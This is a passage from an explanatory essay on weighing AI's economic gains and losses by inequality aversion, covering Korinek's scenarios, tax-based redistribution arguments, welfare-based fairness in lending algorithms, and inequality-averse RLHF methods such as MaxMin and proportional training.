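The test is much harder to pass in a variant where AI's abilities and use match those in the substantial scenario, but AI replaces people as often as in the extreme one and the supply of capital responds little to higher returns. GDP then rises by 7.2 per cent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of the gain.

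None of the scenarios is a forecast, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign them probabilities. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes McCrory, a co-author, as saying they are "not predetermined". Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports a survey of more than 10,000 Americans, whose typical expectations imply something close to the substantial scenario. About 10 per cent of respondents had views in line with the extreme one.

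Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticises the model for calculating GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether people could afford to buy it. Workers who lose their income normally spend less, which can lead to other people losing their jobs. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They also assume that someone who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage in the new one, although displaced workers often take a lasting pay cut. Both simplifications make the extreme scenario look better for workers, while leaving out AI's value in unpaid work at home makes it look worse.

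### The equal income that would be just as good

GDP growth of 32.4 per cent and unemployment of 11.9 per cent are hard to weigh against each other. One way to combine them is to find the *equally distributed equivalent income*, an idea usually credited to the economist Anthony Atkinson. This is the income that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, according to the social welfare function. With the isoelastic function, it is

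[average of y^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)),

or the geometric mean of incomes when ε = 1. For two people with $25,000 and $100,000, it is $62,500 at ε = 0, $50,000 at ε = 1 and $40,000 at ε = 2. At ε = 1, a society in which both had $50,000 would therefore be just as good, although it would have $25,000 less in total. Unlike a weighted sum, this measure is in ordinary dollars and doesn't depend on whose weight the analyst sets to 1. It also handles large changes correctly.

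The scenarios don't specify who owns capital, so the calculation needs further assumptions. The example here is a labour force of 100 people with an average income of $100,000 without AI, 60 per cent of it from work and 40 per cent from capital. Ten of these people own all the capital, and all ten keep cognitive jobs. A tax on capital income funds a payment of $20,000 to each unemployed person. Applying the extreme scenario's changes in wages, jobs and capital income gives the following distribution.

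| Group | People without AI | Income | People in extreme scenario | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital owners | 10 | $454,500 | 10 | $756,900 |
| Other cognitive workers | 50 | $62,500 | 37 | $55,300 |
| Workers in other jobs | 36 | $62,500 | 41 | $83,500 |
| Unemployed | 4 | $20,000 | 12 | $20,000 |

At ε = 0, the equally distributed equivalent is average income, which rises from $100,000 to $132,800. At ε = 1, the equivalent rises only from $72,800 to $75,300. At ε = 2, it falls from $62,600 to $56,400, so the country would be better off without AI. The break-even ε is about 1.2, so the extreme scenario raises welfare at the 1.0 that HM Treasury uses for discounting but lowers welfare at the 1.3 it uses for distribution.

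Who owns the capital can change whether the analysis favours the deployment. The next table shows the percentage change in equally distributed equivalent income if everyone owned the same amount of capital, if the top ten people owned 80 per cent and the other 90 shared the rest equally, and if the top ten owned everything.

| ε | Equal ownership | Top tenth own 80% | Top tenth own all |
|---|---|---|---|
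| 0 | +33% | +33% | +33% |
| 1 | +32% | +15% | +3% |
| 2 | +31% | +7% | −10% |

With equal ownership, even an unemployed person gets about $70,000 a year from capital, so the choice of ε hardly matters. In the middle column, cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn about as much in total as they would without AI, because their small share of capital income makes up for their lower wage. The choice of ε reverses the conclusion only when ownership is very concentrated. Forecasting who will own the capital is therefore at least as important as choosing the right ε.

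If the top tenth own everything, the substantial scenario raises the equally distributed equivalent by about 3 per cent at ε = 1. This is nearly as much as in the extreme scenario, although the GDP gain is only a quarter as large. At ε = 2, the substantial scenario still raises the equivalent slightly, but the extreme scenario greatly reduces it. A government averse to inequality could reasonably prefer the slower path.

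The result at ε = 2 is sensitive to the income of the unemployed. In the extreme scenario, twelve people on $20,000 account for about a third of the calculation. If the benefit were $40,000 in both cases, the equally distributed equivalent would rise by nearly 2 per cent instead of falling by 10 per cent.

Lower unemployment doesn't always raise welfare, however. Korinek and colleagues also run the extreme scenario with wages that adjust immediately. Unemployment is then only 3.1 per cent and GDP is 36.6 per cent higher than without AI, but the cognitive wage is 42.2 per cent lower. If the top tenth own all the capital, the equally distributed equivalent at ε = 1 is about $72,700, slightly below its level without AI. A government that looked only at jobs and output would prefer this version, even though it leaves half the population on about $36,000.

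Another way to adjust income for inequality uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) multiplies income per head by one minus the Gini coefficient, then divides by consumer prices. Without the price adjustment, this measure falls by about 3 per cent in the extreme scenario if the top tenth own all the capital. It weights people by their income rank rather than their income level, so analysts don't need to choose ε, but they also can't adjust how much inequality counts.

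All of these measures compare distributions without tracking what happens to each person. Suppose an electrician's income rises from $62,500 to $83,500 while an accountant's falls from $83,500 to $62,500. Neither the Gini coefficient nor the equally distributed equivalent changes, because the set of incomes is the same. Someone who gives weight to losses themselves, as Lehr and Restrepo's stability-minded firm does, would count the accountant's loss against the change. They would also find the extreme scenario harder to accept at every ε, since 37 of the 100 people take a pay cut of about $7,200 and roughly eight more lose their jobs.

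## Whether taxes should do the redistributing

The AI service in the running example fails at ε = 1 only because the winners keep everything they gain. Many economists therefore object to distributional weights altogether. They think a government should approve the option with the largest unweighted gain, then use taxes and benefits to redistribute the money.

Suppose the government approves the service and collects $150 from each winner. A quarter of the money is lost to administration and weaker incentives to work, so each loser receives $112.50.

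| Option | Each winner | Each loser | Weighted total at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the service | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Approve it without a transfer | +$300 | −$100 | −$100,000 |
| Approve it with the transfer | +$150 | +$12.50 | +$200,000 |

An analyst who compares only the first two rows rejects the service and so gives up an outcome that all 2,000 people would prefer. Rejecting the service also redistributes money, but less efficiently than the tax. It costs the winners $300 for every $100 it saves the losers, so the losers receive a third of what the winners give up, compared with three quarters under the tax.

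### Why taxes seem to do it better

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose a project changes the income of everyone who earns z by an amount b(z). For the AI service, b is +$300 at $100,000 and −$100 at $25,000. If T is the existing tax schedule, the government can replace it with

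T′(z) = T(z) + b(z).

The winners now pay $300 more and the losers pay $100 less, so everyone has what they had before the service arrived. This leaves the government with $200,000, the unweighted net gain, which it can give to anyone. A project with a larger unweighted gain leaves more to hand out, so it can do at least as well as one with a smaller gain under any social welfare function, however averse to inequality.

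This adjustment doesn't discourage work any further, although higher taxes on the rich normally do. The service raises the reward for earning $100,000 rather than $25,000 by $400, and the new tax schedule removes that $400. Assuming that a quarter of the transfer is lost is therefore more cautious than the proof requires.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) apply similar reasoning to legal rules in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. Suppose high earners pay 30 per cent of each extra dollar in tax, and a rule designed to help the poor takes another 1 per cent. They keep 69 cents, just as they would under a 31 per cent tax, so the rule discourages work as much as the tax would, and it also distorts the activity it regulates.

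Their main example is a court system that charges rich people more than the harm they cause in accidents and poor people less, so the rich take too much care and the poor too little. Compared with charging everyone for the actual harm, the poorest person gains $500 and the richest, who earns $100,000, loses $1,000, with the change falling steadily as income rises. If incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, the rule wastes an average of $250 per person. A government that dropped the rule and made the income tax steeper to match could leave everyone as well off as they were under the rule and have $250 per person left to spend.

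On this view, a regulator that regularly blocked AI services because they favoured high earners would lower the reward for becoming a high earner, as a tax does, but society would also lose the services.

### When the transfer doesn't follow

The argument holds only if the transfer actually happens. *Redistribution with Political Constraints* (Weisbach 2024) reviews the evidence for the United States and defends the objection to weights. Weisbach answers critics including Lee Fennell and Richard McAdams, who argue that tax laws are hard to pass and so lag behind other changes. Another of these critics, Alex Raskolnikov, studied decades of changes in areas such as trade, immigration and antitrust law, and found that Congress did little to compensate the people those changes harmed.

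Weisbach replies that taxes don't have to respond to each change separately. If one change moves $100 from rich to poor and another moves $70 back, a single adjustment of $30 is enough. Congress also adjusts taxes often, and passed 62 major income tax laws between 1980 and 2019. From 1979 to 2014, income per person before taxes and transfers grew by 27 per cent in the bottom half of the population and by 157 per cent in the top 1 per cent. After taxes and transfers, it grew by 59 and 105 per cent.

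These figures are good evidence that American redistribution responds to inequality, but the gap still widened. Weisbach accepts that the data can't show whether Congress offset the effects of legal changes in particular. The data are even weaker evidence of whether Congress would offset the effects of one AI service.

An analyst who is unsure whether the transfer will happen can assign it a probability. At ε = 1, the service is worth +$200,000 with the transfer and −$100,000 without it, so approval is better than rejection if the probability of a transfer is above one third. At the British exponent of 1.3, the probability must be above about 58 per cent. As ε grows without limit, the threshold approaches 89 per cent.

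Liscow (2018), in *Is Efficiency Biased?*, suggests that we should support policies with the largest unweighted gain only if governments compensate the poor, or if such policies benefit rich and poor equally over time. The second condition matters for AI because a person who loses $100 from one service might gain as much from several others. But if most services favour people with high incomes, poorer people's losses add up.

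Weisbach would keep distribution out of legal rules even if taxes failed to adjust. A government that can tilt rules towards the poor can also tilt them towards the rich, and control of government changes hands. Suppose one administration moves $100,000 to the poor at a cost of $20,000, and the next moves it back at the same cost. The two transfers cancel out, but $40,000 is lost. A published formula with a positive ε reduces this danger because it can never favour the rich, although a new administration can still withdraw it, as happened to the 2023 revision of Circular A-4.

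The objection can also fail completely. Weisbach notes that the income tax was unconstitutional in the United States between 1895 and 1913, so the government could not have used it then to compensate the losers from any policy.

### Losses that income doesn't reveal

An income tax treats people with the same income alike, but a new technology affects them differently. Weisbach gives the example of a trade restriction, which helps workers in the protected industry and raises prices for everyone else, including people who earn the same as those workers. An income tax can at best compensate each income group on average.

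Suppose 10,000 people earn $25,000 and the AI service harms only 1,000 of them, who all do the same kind of work. Giving everyone earning $25,000 another $100 to cover the loss would cost $1 million, more than three times the winners' total gain. If the winners again pay $150 each, $112,500 reaches the group, or $11.25 per person. Those who lost work are still $88.75 worse off each, while the other 9,000 receive $11.25 each without having lost anything.

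The weighted total at ε = 1 is still +$200,000, because income-based weights treat two people on $25,000 the same. Someone concerned only with income inequality can therefore accept the transfer, but someone who objects to the service because it takes away people's livelihoods can't. The two positions also differ when losses are large. A worker who falls from $25,000 to $15,000 has a weight two thirds higher than before at ε = 1, and giving a few dollars to each of that worker's neighbours is a bad substitute for compensating the worker.

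Hylland and Zeckhauser recognise this limit and would accept a smaller total gain in return for a more even spread when a project affects people within an income group differently. This doesn't always favour projects aimed at the poor. In their example, every project reaches only half of each income group, and people don't know in advance whether they will benefit. The government should then choose the project that mainly benefits the rich, who can bear the uncertainty more easily, and use taxes to share the average gain.

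*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) considers people who differ in their tastes as well as their ability to earn. It finds that governments should still leave goods markets undistorted, but only if those tastes meet certain conditions.

A government can go beyond the income tax and pay displaced workers directly. This works well when a factory closes and everyone knows who worked there. It is harder when an AI service takes a few orders a month from thousands of freelance translators, because nobody can easily tell which of them lost $100 to the service and which had a bad year. Kaplow and Shavell admit that a few people might lose in practice, but see no reason to expect legal rules to treat people within an income group more equally than taxes do. Their point is fair for accident law, where only the people in a lawsuit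 are affected, but weaker when the alternative is to block the service, because blocking it protects exactly the people who would have lost.

### Weights from the cost of a transfer

If moving money from rich to poor is costly, the argument for leaving redistribution to taxes itself implies weights. In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) estimates that, after people adjust how much they earn, giving a dollar to the lowest earners through the American tax system costs the government about $1.15, while a dollar of tax cuts for the highest earners costs about $0.65. Taking a dollar from the highest earners therefore raises about 65 cents, enough to give the lowest earners about 57 cents.

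These are the inverse-optimum weights described earlier, used here to measure the cost of moving money between income groups through taxes. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers through the existing tax system, after counting the money lost in the transfer. The table applies the weights to three projects with 1,000 people in each group, treating one group as the top of the income distribution and the other as the bottom.

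| Effect on each person | Unweighted total | Weighted by cost of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rich gain $300, poor lose $100 | +$200,000 | +$80,000 |
| Rich gain $150, poor lose $100 | +$50,000 | −$17,500 |
| Rich lose $150, poor gain $100 | −$50,000 | +$17,500 |

The AI service in the first row passes comfortably. The project in the second row passes the unweighted sum even though its winners couldn't afford to compensate the losers. The government could change taxes to give the rich the same $150 and take the same $100 from the poor, and it would have $17,500 left over. The project in the third row fails the unweighted sum even though it gets 67 cents to the poor for each dollar it costs the rich, compared with 57 cents through the tax system.

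Even people who disagree about inequality can accept these weights, provided the transfers take place. Someone with an ε of 1 would give the losers of the AI service four times the winners' weight, far above the ratio of 1.77 that Hendren's figures imply. That person should think American taxes redistribute too little. If taxes rose to the level they considered best, transfers would become more costly until the two sets of weights matched. If taxes stay where they are and nobody compensates the losers, they have no reason to give up the weight of 4.

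The weights also vary between countries. Hendren cites estimates for France that put the weight on the richest people close to zero, which means that raising their taxes would bring in almost no extra revenue. If a French project mainly enriched them, taxes could transfer very little of the gain to anyone else.

### Pay and benefits aren't the same

So far this analysis has treated a dollar of benefits as fully replacing a dollar of pay, but many people don't see it that way. In *Redistribution For Realists*, Liscow (2022) accepts that taxes are the better tool in theory, but argues that people judge each area of policy separately. Many who resist redistribution through taxes support it when it takes the form of transport, food or housing. In *Democratic Law and Economics*, Liscow connects this to a common belief that taxes should reward what people deserve.

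Weisbach thinks part of the evidence is weak. One survey that Liscow cites seems to have asked whether the economy unfairly favours powerful interests, and someone could say yes because they want better enforcement of competition law. But the Finnish survey described earlier found a similar pattern, with most opponents of a cash transfer still preferring more equal wages.

Resistance to taxes makes the transfer less likely, which the probabilities above already cover. The losers may also prefer earning $100 to receiving $112.50. The analyst should then record a larger loss, because it would take more than $100 to make up for losing the work. If the winners gave up their entire gain, each loser would receive $225, so some transfer can leave everyone better off unless a loser would need more than $225 to make up for $100 of lost pay.

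### Losers in other countries

A government can tax the winners within its borders, but its income tax doesn't automatically pay anyone abroad. Income differences are also much larger in international comparisons. At ε = 1.4, a dollar to someone on $1,000 a year counts about 239 times as much as a dollar to someone on $50,000 (50^1.4 ≈ 239).

Weights this large can overwhelm every domestic effect. At ε = 1.4, the AI service in the running example has a weighted total of −$396,000. If it also saved 63 cents a year for each of 1,000 people living on $1,000, only $630 in total before weighting, it would roughly break even.

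Part of this gap may come from measuring incomes badly. If $1,000 in the poorer country bought what $2,500 buys in the richer one, the ratio of the weights at $1,000 and $50,000 would fall from 239 to about 66. The rest follows from treating an extra dollar as worth less to someone with a higher income. A dollar is more than a third of a day's income for a person on $1,000 a year, and less than 1 per cent for a person on $50,000.

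Several methods keep such weights from determining the whole result. Suppose an AI service gives $300 each to 1,000 Americans with incomes of $50,000 and costs 1,000 people abroad, with incomes of $1,000, $20 each. The table shows the result at ε = 1.4, measured in dollars to a person with an income of $50,000. The third row shows the result if each group earns its own country's median income.

| Method | Relative weight on losses abroad | Weighted total |
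|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for everyone | 239 | −$4.48 million |
| Residents only | 0 | +$300,000 |
| Weights relative to each country's median | 1 | +$280,000 |
| Weights capped at 5 and 0.2 | 2.7 | +$247,000 |

Counting only residents is simple and suits a government that answers only to them, but it ignores the harm to people abroad. Measuring each person against their own country's median includes that harm. But it gives the typical resident of a poor country the same weight as the typical resident of a rich one, so the weights no longer reflect how much a dollar matters to each person.

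Caps were designed for incomes within one country, where extreme weights already cause problems. In *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, Hahn and Muller (2023) calculated that, with standard weights, 66 per cent of the net benefits of a stricter American limit on fine particles in the air went to the poorest 0.01 per cent of households. They call this the "dictator paradox", because a method meant to promote fairness lets a few people decide the result. The Federal Emergency Management Agency avoids it by treating every household below the 5th percentile of income as if it were at that percentile.

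Equitable Growth (2025), an American research organisation, argues that without the caps of 5 and 0.2 described earlier, extreme weights could discredit weighting. In analyses that span countries, these caps remove too much of the variation in weights. With an American median of $78,400 and η = 1.4, the weight reaches 5 at an income of about $24,800, so someone on $1,000 gets the same weight as someone with nearly 25 times as much.

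Hahn and Muller found that grouping households differently can change whether a policy passes. An appraisal that treats everyone in a country as having its average income has the same problem, because the poorest people there lose most of the extra weight their low incomes would give them.

Separate reporting avoids choosing among these methods. In *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft American circular, Blomquist recommends basing the main estimate on ordinary market values and showing the net benefits for each group of interest alongside it. For the service in the table, that means reporting a gain of $300,000 at home and a loss of $20,000 abroad. An analyst could add that the total becomes negative if losses abroad count more than 15 times as much as gains at home, which happens when ε is above about 0.69. This is the best of the responses because it shows officials the trade-off,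 although they still have to decide how to weigh the two groups.

The case for transfers is in one way stronger when the losers are abroad than when they are at home. Blocking the service would cost $300,000 to prevent a $20,000 loss. Even if a quarter of the money were lost in transit, about $27 from each American winner, or $27,000 in total, would fully compensate the people abroad. But a government can't use the low cost of compensation to defend the service if it refuses to pay that compensation.

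### When a government or a company can leave it to taxes

A government can reasonably leave redistribution to taxes when it expects to make the transfer, or when its tax system reliably offsets such changes over time. The transfer must also be able to reach the people who lose. These conditions are most likely to hold when losses are small and spread widely across an income group, in a country with a responsive tax system. Even then, the government should weight gains and losses by the cost of transfers instead of simply adding them up.

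The conditions are least likely to hold when losses are large and concentrated in one occupation or town, or when they fall abroad. If a government can make a targeted payment, it should approve the service and pay. If it can't or won't, it should judge the service as it will actually operate, using weights that reflect how much the losses matter.

A company can't tax, so it can't carry out the transfer the argument depends on. It can sometimes pay the losers itself. If the developer of the AI service could identify them, it could add $100 to each winner's bill and pass the money on to the losers. But a rival that didn't compensate the losers could charge less, and a developer that gives its service away has no bills to add the charge to.

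A company that doesn't pay has to estimate how likely the government is to pay instead. At ε = 1, and with the transfer described at the start, a chance above one third would justify launching the service. The government's ability to tax the winners isn't enough by itself, particularly if the company is lobbying against the tax.

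## Writing inequality aversion into an algorithm's objective

Analysts can apply equity weights to the gains and losses from an existing AI system, and developers can also build the weights into the system's *objective*, the quantity it maximises when it learns or makes decisions. Most systems maximise average accuracy or average reward, which counts everyone equally. Replacing the average with an inequality-averse social welfare function gives priority to people who would otherwise do badly.

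### A lender with two loans

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes a procedure in which the developer specifies who counts and how each possible decision would affect them, chooses a welfare function, and has a computer find the decisions that maximise it within the budget.

Suppose a lender can make two loans and has four applicants, whose well-being it can measure on a scale from 0 to 100. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, show that the lender can score each applicant separately. If someone's well-being is b without a loan and b + a with one, approving them adds

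[(b + a)^(1−γ) − b^(1−γ)] / (1−γ), or ln(b + a) − ln b when γ = 1,

to social welfare. The lender approves the applicants with the highest scores. Chen and colleagues call the parameter α, but it has the role of γ here because the function applies to well-being rather than income.

| Applicant | Without a loan | With a loan | Score at γ = 0 | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
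| Ana | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.0042 |
| Ben | 40 | 56 | 16 | 0.34 | 0.0071 |
| Carla | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.0167 |
| Dev | 10 | 13 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.0231 |

At γ = 0, Ana and Ben get the loans because they gain the most. Carla replaces Ana once γ is above about 0.67, and Dev replaces Ben above about 1.2.

Dev's 13 is an average. Suppose he has a 75 per cent chance of repaying and ending up at 16, and a 25 per cent chance of defaulting and ending up at 4. Chen and colleagues apply the function to expected well-being, so their method is ex ante. An ex post lender would apply it to 16 and 4 separately. At γ = 2, the loan to Dev would then reduce welfare, and the lender would choose Carla and Ben. With the same γ, a lender can therefore end up lending to the worst-off applicant or withholding the loan to protect him, depending on whether its method is ex ante or ex post.

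A lender that already uses machine learning can add the welfare function in two ways. It can train a model to predict repayment as accurately as possible and use the function only when deciding whom to approve. Or it can train the model to minimise

prediction error − λ × social welfare,

where λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for welfare. The first method works with any prediction model, while the second depends on whether a computer can solve the combined problem efficiently.

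In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) used a third method, which minimises error while keeping welfare above a fixed floor. They defend it by appealing to what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone, an argument Parfit rejects. In their experiments, raising the floor made predictions less accurate but narrowed the differences in error rates between groups.

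A developer shouldn't simply minimise inequality, because that can mean choosing a model that is worse for most people. Suppose one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is perfectly equal, but the second gives four people between 0.1 and 0.5 more and the fifth only 0.02 less. The isoelastic function ranks the second model higher unless the inequality-aversion parameter γ is above about 65.

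### Equal rates between groups

Most research on fairness in machine learning compares groups, such as men and women, and tries to make some rate equal between them. Chen and colleagues examine three such rules, which in the case of loans are:

- *Demographic parity*: the lender approves the same share of each group.
- *Equalised odds*: the lender approves the same share of each group's qualified applicants, meaning those who would repay.
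- *Predictive rate parity*: the same share of approved applicants in each group is qualified.

They model two groups, one of which starts out worse off, to see when maximising welfare would produce these results. If the lender approves some but not all of each group, welfare is highest when the last person approved in each group adds the same amount to it. The two groups' approval rates can still be very different at that point.

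In one scenario, the worse-off group also tends to gain less from approval, and the lender approves 60 per cent of all applicants. Maximising welfare then gives the two groups equal approval rates, or demographic parity, at γ = 0.83. As γ rises past that value, the higher approval rate shifts from the better-off group to the worse-off group. Demographic parity usually corresponds to a γ below 1 in the model, so someone who cares more about the worse off should want to approve a larger share of them than of everyone else.

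The exception is when approval would harm some people, for example because they would default and lose their homes. In a scenario where a loan would hurt a third of the worse-off group and the lender approves 80 per cent of applicants, no γ leads to equal approval rates, because equal rates would require lending to people who are better off without the money.

The other two rules depend on how many loans there are. If the lender can approve exactly as many people as are qualified, both rules hold only when it approves all the qualified applicants and nobody else, which is perfect accuracy with no extra priority for anyone. If there are fewer loans than qualified applicants, equalised odds generally corresponds to a lower γ than demographic parity does, and predictive rate parity holds almost automatically because nearly everyone approved is qualified. These results assume that, within each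 group, qualified people gain more from approval than unqualified people.

Stricter parity can leave every group worse off. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another. Under a stricter parity rule, it approves 44 and 28. The gap shrinks from 20 to 16, but eight people lose their loans and nobody gains one. This resembles the levelling down that Parfit objects to. If loans benefit the people who get them, a welfare function ranks the original outcome higher at every γ.

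Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen with the support vector machine, a common classifier that separates approvals from rejections with a flat boundary. They limited how closely the classifier's scores could track group membership, then gradually tightened the limit. Tightening it often changed nobody's result, although it made the classifier fit the data less well. At other points it took approvals away from one group without giving any to the other. They found such losses in Adult, a standard dataset of American census records.

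Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who are approved, so even a ruinous loan would count as a benefit. If the eight people in the example would all have defaulted, the stricter rule might have left them better off. We can't judge a parity rule from approval rates alone, because we also need to know how approval affects people.

### The worst off and the most helped

Public agencies often ration help by vulnerability. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes homelessness services that use algorithms to predict clients' risks, and schools that use them to find students who might drop out. These risk scores estimate how badly someone will do without help, which is b in the lender's formula, but not the difference help would make, which is a.

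Ranking the loan applicants by vulnerability puts Dev first and Ana last, while ranking them by benefit does the reverse. At γ = 1, Carla comes first and Dev last. An agency that always serves the most vulnerable first acts as if γ were extremely high. To use a moderate γ, it also has to estimate benefits, for example by running trials that compare people who received help with similar people who didn't.

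Moon and Guha study a different problem with strict rankings, which can greatly affect the relative chances of groups that nobody meant to rank. Using October 2024 data on people in a large North American city's shelters, they suppose that every family gets permanent housing before any single adult. Refugee claimants there are more likely than others to be in families. With homes for 5 per cent of people, 5.5 per cent of refugee claimants would get one, compared with 4.4 per cent of everyone else. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it gives refugee claimants a 26 per cent better chance.

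Reserving 70 per cent of the homes for families and 30 per cent for single adults would reduce this advantage to 13 per cent. It would also give single adults some chance of a home before every family has one, which the strict ranking does not. But fixed shares, like the ranking, don't account for how much each person would benefit from a home. Someone who would recover quickly with a home has the same chance as someone in the same category who mainly needs medical care.

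### How pooled ratings favour the majority

Chatbot developers rarely know how an answer affects someone's life, so they collect preferences instead. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with a high predicted reward. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

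Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, explain how it can ignore a large minority. The usual reward model assumes that the share of people who prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. If 51 per cent of raters prefer answer 1, its reward is higher by ln(51/49), or 0.04. That tiny difference is enough for a chatbot that maximises reward to give answer 1 every time, so the other 49 per cent never get the answer they prefer. Developers often penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, which softens the effect but doesn't make answers proportional to preferences.

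Suppose 80 per cent of raters like short answers and 20 per cent like detailed ones. The table shows how satisfied each group would be with three types of answer, on an invented scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Detailed | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Training on everyone's ratings together leads to short answers, which give the minority a satisfaction of only 0.2. Even if developers could measure satisfaction directly and maximised its average, they would choose short answers, which average 0.84, over medium ones, which average 0.70.

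### Maximin training

MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead aims to make the least satisfied group of raters as satisfied as possible. Training of this kind has four steps:

1. Sort raters into groups with similar preferences.
2. Train a separate reward model for each group.
3. Calculate the average reward that the chatbot's current answers would earn from each group.
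4. Adjust the chatbot to raise the lowest average, then repeat from step 3.

In the example, maximin leads to medium answers, which give both groups 0.7. If the chatbot always has to give the same type of answer, the isoelastic function also favours medium answers when γ is above about 1.16.

However, comparisons between answers can't show which group is less satisfied. The reward formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 0.6 to all of the minority's rewards would fit its ratings equally well. Short answers would then score 1.0 with the majority and 0.8 with the minority, medium answers would score 0.7 and 1.3, and maximin would choose short answers. The developer has to decide where zero is on each group's scale, perhaps by setting the original chatbot's reward to zero for everyone. Prioritarians face the same problem in deciding where well-being is zero, but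 here each group needs its own zero point.

### Answers in proportion to the population

Kim and colleagues want a chatbot to give each answer roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best. Their method doesn't compare satisfaction between groups or require knowing who belongs to which group. For each answer, they find the rival it does worst against and record the share of people, u, who prefer the answer to that rival. The share of people whose favourite it is can't be larger than u. The chatbot then gives each answer with a probability of u divided by the sum of all the u's.

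In the example, u is 0.8 for short answers and 0.2 for each of the others, so the probabilities are two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. Detailed answers appear slightly less often than the minority's 20 per cent share would justify. Pairwise comparisons cannot guarantee exact proportions, because populations with different favourites can produce identical results in every comparison.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With ordinary training, the recommended film ranked above a randomly chosen one 78 per cent of the time, but some people's favourites were never recommended. With proportional training, that figure fell to 60 per cent, but every film was recommended at least 49 per cent as often as its share of fans would justify. They also trained a small language model to write in different styles, with GPT-4.1 standing in for human raters. There,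 the equivalent of the 49 per cent figure was 38 per cent under a standard method and 50 per cent under proportional training, while the model's win rate against its original version fell only from 85 to 84 per cent.

Proportional training also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with 20 per cent of the population cannot raise its favourite answer's share above 60 per cent. But the method is based only on favourites, so it makes little use of compromises that nobody ranks first.

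| Training | Majority's average satisfaction | Minority's average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Proportional | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Maximin | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Separate answers for each group | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The last row shows that much of the conflict comes from using one chatbot for everyone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, train a small number of versions instead. Their method assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's ratings, retrains each model mainly on its own users' ratings, and repeats. In simulations of walking robots, this produced higher welfare than a single version or one for each user. Separate versions for every user did worse because each had too few ratings to learn from. They would also be hard to check for safety, since an exoskeleton maker, for example, might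 be able to test five versions but not 5,000.

### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to predict them from descriptions of the raters. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a welfare function to decide which comparisons to ask a person about.

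They define each person's utility, U, as 1 minus the average squared error in that person's predicted ratings. Asking the person about a comparison removes its error. The value of asking is roughly

expected error removed × w × (U + 0.5)^(−γ),

where w is a fixed weight that can be higher for a group the developer wants to favour. (They write the curvature as ρ, which equals 1 − γ.) The method asks about the comparison with the highest value, updates that person's U, and continues until the budget runs out. Since nobody knows the true errors in advance, it estimates them by checking one model's predictions against those of three others.

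Ding and colleagues tested this on simulated people with known preferences. With γ = 0 and true answers for 20 per cent of comparisons, average utility in a collection representing people from Africa rose from 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.86 when choosing comparisons at random. Utility among the worst-served tenth rose from 0.77 to 0.88, compared with 0.82 for random choice.

Changing γ made little difference. Raising it from 0 to 6 with equal fixed weights increased the worst-served tenth's utility by at most 0.003 in any of the four main collections. Utilities were close together and the method adds 0.5 to each of them, which helps explain the small effect. At the start, even γ = 6 gives someone at 0.77 only about 25 per cent more weight than someone at 0.82. Without the added 0.5, the difference would be about 44 per cent.

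Fixed weights had a much larger effect. At γ = 0, doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of people gave them more than a third of the questions and raised their utility by 0.09 to 0.10, at the expense of others. But most of these differences disappeared once the researchers trained chatbots on the ratings. In the two collections that compared four combinations of γ and fixed weights, no measure of how well the chatbots predicted the preferences of people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 percentage points across them. Choosing comparisons by this method instead of at random improved the same measures by at least 0.37 points. So far, the evidence for asking people about comparisons that AI predicts badly is stronger than the evidence for any particular γ.

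### When an assistant should ask a question

A chatbot can also learn about unusual preferences by asking the user, although questions take time. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models an assistant that must make n yes-or-no choices for a user, such as which sights to include in a travel plan. It asks about k of them and guesses the rest. If B guesses are wrong, the user's utility is n − k − B, so answering a question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does.

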